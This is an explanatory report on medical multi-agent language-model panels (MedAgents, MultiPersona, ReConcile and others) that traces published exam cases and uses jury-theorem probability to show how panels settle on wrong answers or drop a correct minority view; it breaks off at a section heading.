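# How panels of simulated medical specialists can settle on a wrong answer

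## How a panel of simulated specialists arrives at one answer

A medical multi-agent system is a program that asks a language model the same clinical question several times, under different instructions, and combines the replies into one answer. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The design is based on hospital meetings where specialists such as a cardiologist, a radiologist and a surgeon discuss one patient. In 2023 researchers began to publish software versions of these meetings, hoping that the simulated specialists would catch one another's mistakes. They sometimes do, but they can also settle on a wrong answer, in some cases after one of them has already given the right one.

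An agent is one call, or a series of calls, to a language model with its own instructions and its own part in the system. The role those instructions assign, such as "cardiologist", is a persona, which changes the prompt but not the model's training. The agents that analyse one question form a panel, and an agent's first vote is the answer it gives before it receives anything from the others. Most designs add a synthesiser, a generalist agent that merges the panel's analyses into a report or an answer. It is also called a meta-agent, coordinator, moderator or aggregator. This report uses words like "read" and "discuss" as shorthand. An agent reads a colleague's analysis when the program pastes that text into its prompt, so what an agent can check depends on what the program pastes.

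### One model in several roles

The specialists on a panel are usually the same model. In *MedAgents*, Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023) used one OpenAI model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, for every specialist on a panel and left mixing models to future work. They had reason to expect role-play to help anyway, because medical text is scarce compared with general text, and a plain question may fail to draw out what a model did learn in training. Telling the model to answer as a cardiologist might lead it to use knowledge of cardiology that it would otherwise leave unused.

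Some evidence for this came from outside medicine. In *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) had one model play several characters in a single session. GPT-4's score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 57.7% to 68.3%. When it had to write a story containing the answers to ten trivia questions, its score rose from 77.0% to 84.7%. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 2 model did not benefit.

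Tang and colleagues also tested whether the variety of roles mattered, using GPT-3.5 and 300 sampled questions. On US licensing-exam questions, six agents with different specialties scored 64.1% and six with the same specialty scored 59.2%, a difference of about fifteen questions. On Indian entrance-exam questions, the difference was three or four questions. So the personas probably have some effect, though its size is uncertain. Tang and colleagues reviewed 40 wrong answers and traced 77% to medical knowledge that the model either lacked or failed to apply. A better-chosen persona might help the model apply what it knows, but it cannot supply missing knowledge, because a "hepatologist" and a "paediatrician" running on one model have the same gaps.

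Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, raised this objection early. Copies of one model share training data and architecture, and therefore biases, so a discussion among them adds no outside view.

### MedAgents, step by step

MedAgents is worth examining closely because later papers still use it. *TeamMedAgents* (2025), for example, uses it as a baseline, along with two other early designs, MDAgents and ReConcile. The scores in the 2023 and 2024 papers came from models that are now several generations old, but researchers have kept running the workflows with newer models.

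The 2024 version of *MedAgents* includes the example of a three-month-old girl who coughs and struggles for breath while feeding. She has a heart murmur that suggests a ventricular septal defect, a hole between the lower chambers of the heart. The question is which of four abnormalities goes with her condition, and the answer is a deletion on chromosome 22, known as 22q11.

The program begins by choosing specialties. One prompt has the model assign the case to medical fields, usually five, and another has it assign the answer options to two fields. For the infant, it picks fields such as paediatrics, cardiology and neonatology for the case, and includes genetics for the options. Errors can enter at this step. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, describe a run in which MedAgents recruited radiology, internal medicine and surgery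 to interpret a microscope slide of cervical tissue. The panel had no pathologist, and no later step can add one.

Next, each question agent analyses the case without seeing the answer options or the other agents' work. The two option agents then receive the case, the options and those analyses. Their judgement is therefore less independent than the word "panel" suggests, because they receive as background any misreading that several question agents share. They could still notice the misreading, since their prompt includes the case itself.

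The synthesiser then turns all the analyses into a joint report with two parts, "Key Knowledge" and "Total Analysis". In the infant's case, the first report described the heart defect correctly but dismissed the 22q11 deletion as irrelevant.

Each specialist then receives the report and must decide whether "your opinions are consistent with this report", replying only yes or no. An agent that replies no is prompted to suggest changes, and the synthesiser revises the report. This repeats until every agent accepts or the program has made five attempts. If an agent still objects on the fifth, the synthesiser revises the report once more and that version goes forward without a vote. In the infant's case, the objections led to a revised report that named the 22q11 deletion as one of the most common genetic abnormalities associated with such heart defects.

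Finally a decision-making agent receives the question, the options and the final report, and returns a letter.

With the standing instructions left out, the last three stages look like this in the notation of the paper, slightly simplified:

$$R_0 = M(\text{analyses}) \qquad v_i = M(R, d_i) \qquad R' = M(R, \text{objections}) \qquad \text{answer} = M(q, o, R_f)$$

$M$ is the model, $R_0$ is the first report, $R$ is the current one, $R'$ is its revision, and $R_f$ is the final one. Agent $i$ has specialty $d_i$ and casts vote $v_i$. The question with its case description is $q$, and the list of options is $o$. Only the last of the four formulas includes the case. The printed prompts for the report and the votes also contain no case text.

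A voter that has only the report can detect a false general claim, such as that 22q11 deletions have nothing to do with heart defects, but it can't detect that the report left out a symptom, because the symptom is no longer in its prompt. Only the decision-making agent receives the case again, and it is instructed to use the analyses as a guide to the correct response.

The voting prompt also omits the agent's own earlier analysis, so an agent may approve a report that leaves out the drug it first favoured. This happened in another of Tang and colleagues' published examples, in which a student has monthly attacks of chest discomfort, shakiness and sweating, and the question asks for the best long-term drug. Three agents favoured citalopram, the correct answer, while the pulmonology agent favoured propranolol and the psychiatry agent favoured quetiapine. The synthesiser's first report recommended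 citalopram together with propranolol, although the question allowed only one drug. Two agents voted no, and the second report corrected the error by dropping propranolol. But the psychiatry agent had voted yes to the first report, even though it left out quetiapine. A yes vote is therefore weak evidence that an agent's original opinion has survived. Tang and colleagues chose these examples to show the method correcting itself, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

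Their own breakdown suggests that merging the analyses contributed less than the analyses themselves. On licensing-exam questions, ordinary step-by-step prompting scored 55%. Adding the specialist analyses raised the score to 62%, the joint report raised it to 65%, and the votes raised it to 67%.

### Other ways of merging opinions

MultiPersona is based on Wang and colleagues' role-playing method, in which a leader character drafts an answer, asks the other characters for criticism and revises until they are satisfied. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, ran a more regimented version with a medical student, a medical professor and a medical researcher. All three answer, read one another's answers and answer again, and then a final step produces the conclusion. None of the three has a specialty, so any diversity among them comes from seniority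 and style.

*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) first sorts questions by difficulty, an idea taken from triage, in which a family doctor handles a simple complaint alone and refers a complicated one. A moderator agent acting as a general practitioner labels each question low, moderate or high in complexity, and a recruiter agent selects the agents that will answer it. A single doctor agent answers the easy questions. For moderate ones, a team exchanges messages over several rounds, and when its members disagree, the moderator sends each of them feedback. The hardest questions pass through a sequence of teams, from initial assessment to final review, and each team's lead clinician writes a report for the next. A decision-making agent then merges the conversation or the reports into an answer. On average, easy questions took about 15 seconds each, moderate ones about 96 and hard ones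 about 226.

In the version of MAC (Multi-Agent Conversation) that Zhu and colleagues ran, every panel member is a general medical expert rather than a specialist. A supervisor agent reviews the discussion and judges whether the experts agree. It gives the final decision if they do and orders another round if they don't.

ReConcile has no synthesiser at all. Chen and colleagues seated three different models, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, at what they called a round table. Each gives an answer, an explanation and a number for its own confidence. In up to three rounds of discussion, each model receives the others' answers, grouped, with the explanations and confidence figures. The program also shows it a few sample problems in which a human explanation had turned another model away from a wrong answer, as a lesson in how to persuade that model. Discussion stops early if all three agree. A weighted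 vote settles the result:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

For each candidate answer $a$, the program adds up the weights of the agents whose answer $a_i$ equals $a$, then picks the answer with the largest total. Each agent's weight $f(p_i)$ is its stated confidence $p_i$ after a correction. If two agents choose A with weights of 0.3 each and one chooses B with a weight of 0.8, B wins by 0.8 to 0.6, although a simple majority vote would have chosen A. A minority can win only if it is more confident than the majority, and it can win this way even when its answer is wrong.

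Chen and colleagues tested ReConcile on common sense, mathematics and logic, and found that the diversity of the models was critical to its performance. The medical audit by Zhu and colleagues used the same model for every agent in every system, including ReConcile, which makes the designs comparable but removes that diversity. The audit also covers ColaCare, in which doctor agents review a synthesised conclusion much as in MedAgents, and HealthcareAgent, in which reviewers check a preliminary answer for ethics, emergencies and medical errors.

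In each of these designs a wrong answer has its own way in, and usually some way out.

| Design | Where a wrong answer can take hold | Where the design can still correct it |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPersona | The second round, when each role receives the others' answers | The same round, if the role with the right answer gives a reason that changes the others' answers |
| MDAgents | The sorting step, if a hard case goes to a single doctor; the first team's report, on which later teams build | The moderator's feedback, which only disagreement triggers |
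| MAC | The first round, if all the experts agree at once | Any further round the supervisor orders |
| ReConcile | The discussion, or a vote dominated by a confident mistake | The discussion, or a vote in which the correct minority is confident |

### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when the panel settles on a wrong answer and later steps repeat it instead of checking it against the case. Zhu and colleagues find that many of the consequential errors occur at handoffs, where a claim passes from one agent's output into another agent's prompt. Each handoff makes it harder to see where the claim came from, so a guess about an X-ray can be treated as a fact of the case two steps later.

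A panel can settle on a wrong answer in two ways. In the first, all the agents make the same mistake in their first vote, so the panel is unanimous and wrong from the start. The stopping rules count this agreement as success. The MAC supervisor closes the discussion, ReConcile ends early, and the agents in MedAgents may well all vote yes on a report that repeats the mistake. Weighing the panel's opinions carefully cannot help, because none of them is right. To correct the error, an agent would have to reconsider the case itself.

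The other route to a wrong answer is the loss of a correct minority view. One or a few agents hold the right answer while more hold a wrong one. Those in the minority may switch after receiving the majority's arguments, the synthesiser may leave their answer out of the report, or the majority may outvote them in the final count. Zhu and colleagues count a case only if a correct minority view appears and a synthesis or decision step then keeps the majority's answer. They found this in 5.11% of the cases they audited.

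A better synthesiser might keep a correct minority opinion from being lost, but correcting an error the specialists share requires something beyond their opinions, such as a different model, a fresh look at the case or a human clinician. The final report seldom shows which problem occurred, because it can read as confident agreement either way, so the specialists' first votes are needed to tell the two apart.

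### The question sets

Nearly all the evidence about these systems comes from exam questions, which *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as proxies for broad professional competency. These are the main sets:

- MedQA: multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 1,273 of them in the English test set.
- PubMedQA: questions about the abstract of a research paper, to answer with yes, no or maybe.
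- MedXpertQA: 2,450 expert-level text questions, with ten options each.
- MedBullets: 308 case-based questions from a study website, modelled on the later stages of the US exam.
- PathVQA: questions about pathology images, mostly tissue and cells under the microscope.
- VQA-RAD: questions about X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans.
- SLAKE: questions about similar radiology images, in English and Chinese.

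Shao and colleagues built MedicalAgentsBench from eight text sets, including the first four above. It has 862 questions, each chosen because fewer than half of the models they tested answered it correctly. This selection makes the benchmark useful for finding shared errors, but poorly suited to estimating how common they are in ordinary use.

Exam questions provide the clinical findings and list the right answer among the options, and a doctor has neither advantage. The answer keys can also be mistaken, and an answer is scored as wrong whenever it differs from the key. Four medical students checked the candidate questions for MedicalAgentsBench, and the team removed 21 of them, five because the key was mistaken. One key gave the ninth cranial nerve as the nerve for chewing, so a panel that correctly chose the fifth would have been marked wrong.

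## Three exam questions followed from first vote to final answer

To see how a panel reached its answer, a reader needs a trace, the text that each agent produced at each step, rather than a benchmark score. Shao and colleagues published traces for five exam questions. Three of the five involve panels, and only one of those panels ended on a wrong answer. Shao and colleagues explain the outcomes by how well each system handled disagreement, but in several places that explanation does not fit the printed votes and reasons.

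### A cat bite and a bone infection

In one question, a five-year-old girl has trouble walking. A neighbour's cat bit her a week ago, and her parents rinsed the wound with saline. She now has a fever of 39°C, the wound on her thigh is red and swollen, and an MRI shows signs of osteomyelitis, an infection of the bone. The options for the next step in treatment are amoxicillin-clavulanate (A), ampicillin-sulbactam (B), doxycycline (C), fluconazole (D) and vancomycin (E).

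The correct answer is B. Cat bites often transmit a bacterium called *Pasteurella multocida*, and both A and B work against it. Doctors use A for minor infections, but a suspected bone infection needs an intravenous drug such as B. Vancomycin works against Gram-positive bacteria, and *Pasteurella* is Gram-negative, so vancomycin alone would leave the infection that the bite suggests untreated. The case does give a reason to consider vancomycin, because *Staphylococcus* often causes bone infections in children. Vancomycin is a standard treatment for MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many antibiotics.

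Shao and colleagues gave the question to MultiPersona, which simulates a student, a professor and a researcher. In the first round, the student and the researcher chose vancomycin, and the professor chose ampicillin-sulbactam. The student's reasoning was inconsistent, because it called for a drug that would cover MRSA and the common bacteria from cat bites, then chose vancomycin, which does not cover *Pasteurella*, one of those bacteria. The professor gave more weight to the bite and described ampicillin-sulbactam as effective against many of the relevant bacteria.

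Each agent then read the others' answers, and in the second round all three chose vancomycin. The professor now argued that the infection "could be due to MRSA, which is common in such cases", and that only vancomycin was both effective against MRSA and suitable for a severe infection. In the first round, the researcher had similarly faulted the other options for not covering MRSA well enough. The professor dropped its own earlier argument about cat bites without raising any objection to it.

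The agents kept mentioning the bite but stopped considering which bacteria it implied. None of the six replies names *Pasteurella*, though in the first round the student and the professor referred to the bacteria that cat bites transmit. In the second round, the closest reference was the researcher's mention of "potential polymicrobial infections", meaning infections with several kinds of bacteria at once. The final step then treated the bite as evidence for the wrong bacterium, stating that severe symptoms after a cat bite indicate "a strong suspicion for MRSA involvement".

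The wording about MRSA became more certain during the discussion, although no agent added a finding about the girl. The student called MRSA "potential" in the first reply, the professor's second reply said the infection "could be" MRSA, and by the conclusion MRSA was strongly suspected. The professor's qualified claim about vancomycin also became an unqualified statement that only vancomycin effectively targets MRSA. Doxycycline works against it too, as a single model had noted when it answered the same question.

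Still, the worry about MRSA was reasonable. According to the explanation in the answer key, doctors may start with antibiotics that cover MRSA and taper them once laboratory cultures come back. A hospital might well give vancomycin alongside ampicillin-sulbactam for the first few days. But the exam allows only one choice, so a panel that picks vancomycin gets the same score as one that picks the antifungal drug.

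A simple count of the first votes would also have produced the wrong answer, vancomycin, by two to one, so the discussion did not change the result. But it did remove the sign of doubt, and anyone who looked only at the second round would see three agents in full agreement.

### Septic shock

The same program did better on a harder-looking case. A 43-year-old man who injects drugs arrives at the emergency department barely responsive, with skin abscesses and very low blood pressure. The signs suggest septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give him antibiotics, four litres of fluid and then norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. His blood pressure rises only from 80/40 to 85/44. The options for the next step are cardioversion (an electric shock to reset the heart's rhythm), epinephrine, hydrocortisone, more saline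 and phenylephrine.

The correct answer is epinephrine (B), or adrenaline. When norepinephrine is not enough, doctors add either vasopressin or epinephrine, and vasopressin is not one of the options. Hydrocortisone (C), a steroid, is the tempting alternative because it can help in septic shock if the adrenal glands are producing too little of the body's own steroid (adrenal insufficiency).

A single model reasoning step by step chose hydrocortisone. The student and the professor also chose it in their first votes, while the researcher chose epinephrine. The student and the professor then switched to epinephrine, and the researcher switched to hydrocortisone.

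| | Cat bite | Septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, step by step | Vancomycin | Hydrocortisone |
| Student, first → second vote | Vancomycin → vancomycin | Hydrocortisone → epinephrine |
| Professor, first → second vote | Ampicillin-sulbactam → vancomycin | Hydrocortisone → epinephrine |
| Researcher, first → second vote | Vancomycin → vancomycin | Epinephrine → hydrocortisone |
| Panel's final answer | Vancomycin (wrong) | Epinephrine (right) |

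Shao and colleagues credit this success to structured disagreement, which they say made the agents compare their clinical reasons instead of just counting votes. The final step then placed a second drug to raise blood pressure before steroids, as the Surviving Sepsis guidelines do.

The printed text gives little support for this. The final paragraph recommends epinephrine because it narrows the blood vessels and strengthens the heartbeat. It does not mention hydrocortisone or compare the two drugs, and it cites no guideline. The Surviving Sepsis guidelines do appear on the same page, in the explanation accompanying the answer key.

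The agents do seem to have influenced one another. In the first round, only the researcher argued that epinephrine improves the heart's output and blood vessel resistance. In the second round, the student and the professor both gave that reason in nearly the same words, while the researcher switched to adrenal insufficiency, which only the other two had raised. The epinephrine argument was the better one, so it is hard to see why the researcher would have dropped it if the agents had been weighing the two arguments against each other.

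Two agents started with the wrong answer and one with the right answer. All three switched sides, which gave the right answer a majority. If two had started right and one wrong, the same switch would have produced a wrong majority. In both MultiPersona traces, the final answer is the one most agents chose in the second round, so counting that round's votes would have given the same results as the final step.

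Together, the two traces can also be read less favorably. In each panel, one agent began with the right answer while the other two did not, and that agent gave it up after reading their responses. The septic-shock panel ended with the right answer only because the other two agents switched to it at the same time.

### How often answers change anyway

Language models often change an answer when asked again, even without new information. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the answer changes in a debate this accounts for. Five GPT-4o agents answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. The agents disagreed on 1,040 questions, and each agent answered those again in three separate runs, starting from the same first answer each time. In one run, it was only asked to reconsider. In another, it also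 saw the other agents' answers, and in the remaining run it saw both their answers and their reasoning.

Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered on their own, 47% when they received the others' answers, and 51% when they received the others' reasoning. Of the agents that changed after receiving the others' answers, 55% had also changed when reconsidering on their own, though not always to the same option.

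These figures allow a rough estimate for the septic-shock panel. Suppose that each of three agents changes its answer with probability 0.37, independently of the others. Then the chance that all three change is

$$0.37^3 \approx 0.05$$

or about one in twenty. With the 51% rate it is about one in eight. Agents on one panel are not really independent, and a change need not land on the other side's answer, so a clean swap should be rarer than this if nothing but chance is at work. It would still be no great rarity. Even if only one disputed question in fifty produced such a swap, a few hundred disputed questions would supply several, and an author looking for an example of a panel correcting itself could pick one. The repeated phrases point to some real exchange of arguments, but the correct outcome needs no special explanation.

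The rates depend heavily on the model. In the same test, reconsidering alone changed 12% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74% of Qwen3-Plus's. The rates also depend on how the request is worded. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of the answers, and an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%.

Debate programs commonly use prompts that invite agents to change their answers. *UMAS* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty in multi-agent systems, includes one such prompt, which tells each agent to use the others' opinions "as additional advice" and then asks for "an updated answer". Another prompt in the paper adds a warning that the other agents' answers might all be wrong. That warning may matter most for an agent with a correct minority view, because all the others disagree with it.

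### An infant with cloudy lenses

The third panel, run with MedAgents, considered a four-week-old boy who feeds poorly and weighs less than he did at birth. He has jaundice, an enlarged liver and spleen, and cloudy lenses in both eyes. The panel had to identify what could have prevented his symptoms.

The boy most likely has classic galactosaemia, an inherited inability to process galactose, a sugar the body gets from the lactose in milk. By-products of galactose build up in the liver and eyes and damage them. A soy-based formula (B) contains no lactose and would have prevented the damage. Avoiding fruit juice and sweetened foods (A) would have made no difference, since he was living on milk.

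All five printed specialist analyses point towards the right diagnosis, galactosaemia. The genetics, ophthalmology and hepatology agents name it, and the paediatrics and neonatology agents describe a metabolic disorder brought on by feeding. None of the five mentions fruit juice or sweetened food.

That advice first appears in the synthesiser's report, which contains the right diagnosis followed by a claim that other simple sugars could also strain an infant's liver. The resulting recommendation is to avoid fruit juice and sweetened foods as well as switch to soy formula, which amounts to choosing both A and B. The synthesiser had made the same kind of mistake with the two drugs for the student with monthly attacks. In both cases, the merged report was less precise than the best analysis it drew on.

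Six agents voted on the report, the five above and one for clinical nutrition. The ophthalmology, hepatology and nutrition agents voted no. They objected that the damage comes from galactose, not from sugar in general, or that a four-week-old does not drink fruit juice. The other three voted yes.

In this version of MedAgents the agents also gave reasons for their votes, and the three that voted yes had noticed the same problem as the three that voted no. The paediatrics agent replied that the mention of fruit juice mattered little at four weeks but was not openly harmful. The genetics agent called it somewhat tangential, and the neonatology agent saw limited practical relevance. A rule that accepted a report with half the votes would have let the advice stand, but MedAgents requires every agent to approve, so the three objections forced a revision.

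The revised report limits its advice to removing galactose from the diet and states that avoiding fruit juice would not have helped. The final answer is B.

Shao and colleagues attribute the correction to specialist knowledge combined with a step that makes the synthesiser respond to objections. This explanation fits the trace far better than the one they give for the septic-shock case fits its trace. The revised report repeats the ophthalmology agent's point about the lens and the hepatology agent's point about fruit juice, so a reader can follow each objection into the new text. The revision happened because three agents refused to agree, so the caption's description of the correction as "consensus-driven" is odd.

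The correction was easy, though, because the specialists had been right from the start and only had to catch someone else's mistake. The report stated the infant's age, so even a voter that received only the report could tell that the fruit-juice advice was inappropriate. And because the first report already recommended soy formula, the decision-making agent might have chosen B without any revision. Nobody ran the decision step on the first report, so the trace shows that the panel improved the report, but not that the revision changed the answer.

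### Corrections and mistakes without a panel

A single model can also recover from a mistake. Shao and colleagues gave the cat-bite question to Self-Refine, in which one model answers, reviews its own answer and then revises it. They contrast the result with MultiPersona's. In their account, the model moved from broad MRSA cover to a drug aimed at the likely bacterium because reviewing its own work forced it to re-examine its premises.

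The vancomycin answer came from a separate run of ordinary step-by-step prompting, and Self-Refine never chose it in the printed trace. Self-Refine's output named *Pasteurella* as particularly common in cat bites, then gave amoxicillin-clavulanate (A) as its initial answer. It described both A and B as suitable and selected A because doctors often use it for outpatients.

The review that followed labeled this wrong answer correct. The program requested a revision anyway, and the model produced almost the same text with a different last step. This time it picked ampicillin-sulbactam because hospitals commonly use it for osteomyelitis. That is a good reason, and the choice matches the answer key, but the reason did not come from the review, which had found nothing to correct. The model had rated the two drugs nearly equal, and on the second attempt it chose the other one.

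Hao and colleagues' experiment shows that a second attempt can help even without useful criticism. When their agents reconsidered on their own, 1,923 answers changed. Of these, 727 went from wrong to right, 452 from right to wrong, and 744 from one wrong option to another. GPT-4o therefore got more of these disputed questions right after reconsidering. Self-Refine may have succeeded on the cat bite question for the same reason.

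A model working alone can also discount the evidence as it reasons. In one question, a 55-year-old man has been vomiting for a week, and fatty meals and alcohol make it worse. His abdomen is swollen, sounds hollow when tapped, and has a small scar on the lower right side. He also has poorly controlled diabetes. The correct answer is adhesions, bands of scar tissue that form after surgery and can block the bowel. GPT-4o and o3-mini both chose it.

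DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, chose damage to the nerves of the gut, a complication of diabetes. Shao and colleagues write that it first reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it for a weaker one. But in the printed reasoning, which is complete except for a short cut, the model raised diabetic nerve damage early and considered adhesions twice without settling on them. It noted that a swollen, hollow-sounding abdomen pointed more to an obstruction or a bowel that had stopped moving, then explained the finding through diabetes, because nerve damage can also stop the bowel.

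Whether or not DeepSeek-R1 ever held the right answer, it made a clue that pointed elsewhere fit the weaker hypothesis. The cat-bite panel made a similar mistake when it took the bite as a reason to suspect MRSA. DeepSeek-R1 was working alone, without other agents or a synthesiser, so this kind of mistake can happen without a panel. In a panel, one agent can also pass its misreading to the others as a colleague's opinion.

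In the remaining trace, the same model, DeepSeek-R1, answers correctly. A man with HIV develops new lung problems four weeks after starting treatment, although his immune system is recovering. The recovery can cause such a reaction, and the right response is to continue his treatment. DeepSeek-R1 chose that, while GPT-4o-mini chose drug-sensitivity tests and GPT-4o chose to stop the HIV drugs. Shao and colleagues conclude that long reasoning works when it converges on the strongest hypothesis and fails when it moves away from it. This describes the two cases fairly but is of little use for prediction, because the reader needs the answer key to know which hypothesis was strongest.

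### Consensus amplification

Shao and colleagues call the cat-bite failure "consensus amplification". In their explanation, agents that share a bias reason similarly, and their agreement strengthens the error when the system combines their answers. They describe the panel as three independent agents whose rationales all focused on MRSA.

The professor's first vote contradicts this. It was for the right drug, so the panel did not begin with a shared error. Shao and colleagues describe what happened more accurately in the caption to the trace, where they add that the process may suppress correct reasoning as it emerges. *MedAgentAudit* (2025), a study of 3,600 cases run through six multi-agent systems, lists consensus based on shared deficiencies and the suppression of correct minority opinions as separate patterns of failure. They also need different remedies, and this panel needed a way to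 keep the professor's argument under consideration.

The explanation also does not easily account for both MultiPersona cases. Shao and colleagues blame the wrong answer on a lack of "structured disagreement handling" and credit the right one to structured disagreement. Yet the same program handled both questions, with the same three roles and two rounds of voting, and both panels began with a two-to-one majority against the correct answer. If the structure was the same, it can't explain the different outcomes. The arguments may have differed in quality, since the case for epinephrine was specific and the professor's case for ampicillin-sulbactam was vague. That hypothesis is reasonable, but two traces are not enough to test it.

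Some of the printed text is not a raw record either. The step-by-step answer to the cat-bite question includes the remark that "the reasoning incorrectly prioritizes MRSA coverage", followed by the choice of vancomycin. A model is unlikely to describe its own error in the third person and then make it. Someone appears to have edited the trace to point out the mistake, which makes it a poor basis for arguments that depend on exact wording.

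Even an untouched transcript would not show why the professor switched. The model generates an agent's stated reason along with its vote, and that reason may not reflect what determined the vote. The professor's printed reply would look much the same whether the switch happened because of the MRSA argument, because two colleagues disagreed, or because a second call to the model happened to produce a different answer.

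A single trace can show that something is possible, regardless of how Shao and colleagues chose their examples. A correct first vote can disappear within one round, along with the argument behind it, and a synthesiser can add advice that none of the printed analyses contained.

The researchers picked five cases to illustrate patterns of failure and success, so the cases don't show how often each pattern occurs. They came from a benchmark on which MultiPersona scored slightly higher overall than ordinary step-by-step prompting. Results from Hao and colleagues show how selected cases can mislead. Over all 4,900 questions in their main test, they compared majority votes after the agents had exchanged their reasoning with majority votes after the agents had only reconsidered. The exchange turned 107 wrong majority answers into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones. A reader who saw a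 trace from only one of these groups would conclude that discussion helps panels or that it harms them, depending on the group.

A researcher would have to run the cat-bite question many times to find out why the professor switched. In some runs the professor would reconsider alone, in others it would see the two votes for vancomycin, and in the rest it would see both the votes and the reasons for them. If it abandoned the right drug about equally often in all three conditions, its colleagues would have had little influence on the switch.

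Repeated runs would also show how consistently the model gives the same first answer. The published traces contain five first attempts at the cat-bite question: the step-by-step answer, Self-Refine's opening answer and the three first votes. Three of the answers were vancomycin, one was amoxicillin-clavulanate and one was ampicillin-sulbactam. If the same model produced all five, the professor's correct vote may be due less to the persona than to ordinary variation in the model's answers.

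## What probability theory says about agreement between copies of one model

The professor's correct vote in the cat-bite case may have been a lucky draw from a model that usually chose vancomycin. If so, a larger panel would not have helped, because thirty copies of the model would have been more likely than three to produce a majority for vancomycin. Probability theory shows when extra voters improve a decision and how much more a reader should trust an answer when all the agents give it.

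### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, as set out in *Jury Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies to groups that choose between two options by majority vote, such as a jury choosing between guilty and innocent. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so that learning whether one is right doesn't change the probability that the others are. Under these conditions, the chance of a correct majority rises as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and it approaches certainty.

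For three voters who are each right with probability $p$, the chance of a correct majority is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

The first term on the left covers the case where all three are right, and the second covers the three ways exactly two can be right. If $p$ is 0.7, the sum is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so the majority is right more often than a single voter. If $p$ is 0.4, the sum is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the majority is right less often. With nine voters the gap widens, and the majority's probability of being right is about 0.90 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

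This matters for sets such as MedicalAgentsBench, which consists of questions that most of the tested models got wrong. A similar model will often have less than a 50% chance of answering such a question correctly, and voting among its copies can then lower the score. A panel's poor result on the benchmark may therefore come partly from how the questions were selected, and the same panel might gain from voting on an ordinary exam. A newer model that gets most of the selected questions right could also gain from voting on them.

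The theorem also assumes exactly two options, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) points out, and medical exams usually offer four or more. With more options, a large group of independent voters can succeed even if each is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is likelier than any single wrong one. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) give a guarantee of this kind for groups of more than $K/\Delta^2$ agents, where $K$ is the number of options and $\Delta$ is the gap in probability between the right answer and the likeliest wrong one. If agents choose the right one of five options 40% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time, the guarantee requires more than 5/0.25² = 80 agents. The bound is conservative, so smaller groups may also do well, but the panels described so far have only three to about seven agents.

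For more voters to help, the wrong votes must also be spread across several options. If 40% of draws are right and 50% fall on one wrong option, adding voters makes that wrong option more likely to win.

### Unanimity without independence

Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time on two-option questions. On a random 60% of questions, all three give the same shared answer, which is also right 70% of the time. On the rest, they answer independently. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall, but a unanimous answer is right only about 74% of the time, compared with about 93% if they always answered independently.

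| | Independent agents | Shared draw on 60% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 0.7³ = 0.343 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.343 = 0.557 |
| All three wrong | 0.3³ = 0.027 | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.027 = 0.191 |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is right | 0.343 / 0.370 = 93% | 0.557 / 0.748 = 74% |
| Chance that the majority is right | 78% | 73% |

The shared draw doubles the number of unanimous answers, from 37% of questions to 75%, and multiplies the unanimous and wrong ones by seven. It also removes most of the difference between a unanimous vote and a split one. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority of independent voters is right, once the votes are known:

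$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

Here $d$ is the margin, the number of votes for the winner minus the number for the loser. At $p = 0.7$, the majority is right 93% of the time with a margin of three and 70% of the time with a margin of one. In the shared-draw example, a two-to-one split can occur only when the agents answered independently, so the majority is still right 70% of the time. A unanimous answer is right only 74% of the time.

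*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals, proves a general version of this for three voters who are each right with probability $p > 1/2$. As their errors become more correlated, the accuracy of the majority falls steadily from $3p^2 - 2p^3$ to $p$, the accuracy of a single voter.

Separate calls to one model can produce linked votes, as copying does, even though no agent has read another's answer when it casts its first vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, voters who do not influence one another are not necessarily statistically independent, because shared evidence and shared ways of interpreting it also link their votes. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is the normal situation in courtrooms and in many expert panels, because the jurors respond to the truth only through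 one shared body of evidence. A simulated panel shares one case text and, usually, one set of trained weights.

A second example gives nearly the same numbers without any copying. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, which contain a trap that usually misleads it. Its overall accuracy is again 70%. Three calls on any one question are independent, yet a unanimous answer is right only about 75% of the time, because most of the wrong ones come from the trap questions. A majority of three is right on 73.6% of questions. Adding agents can raise that to 75% at most, since a large panel gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trap questions wrong.

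### Different models, similar mistakes

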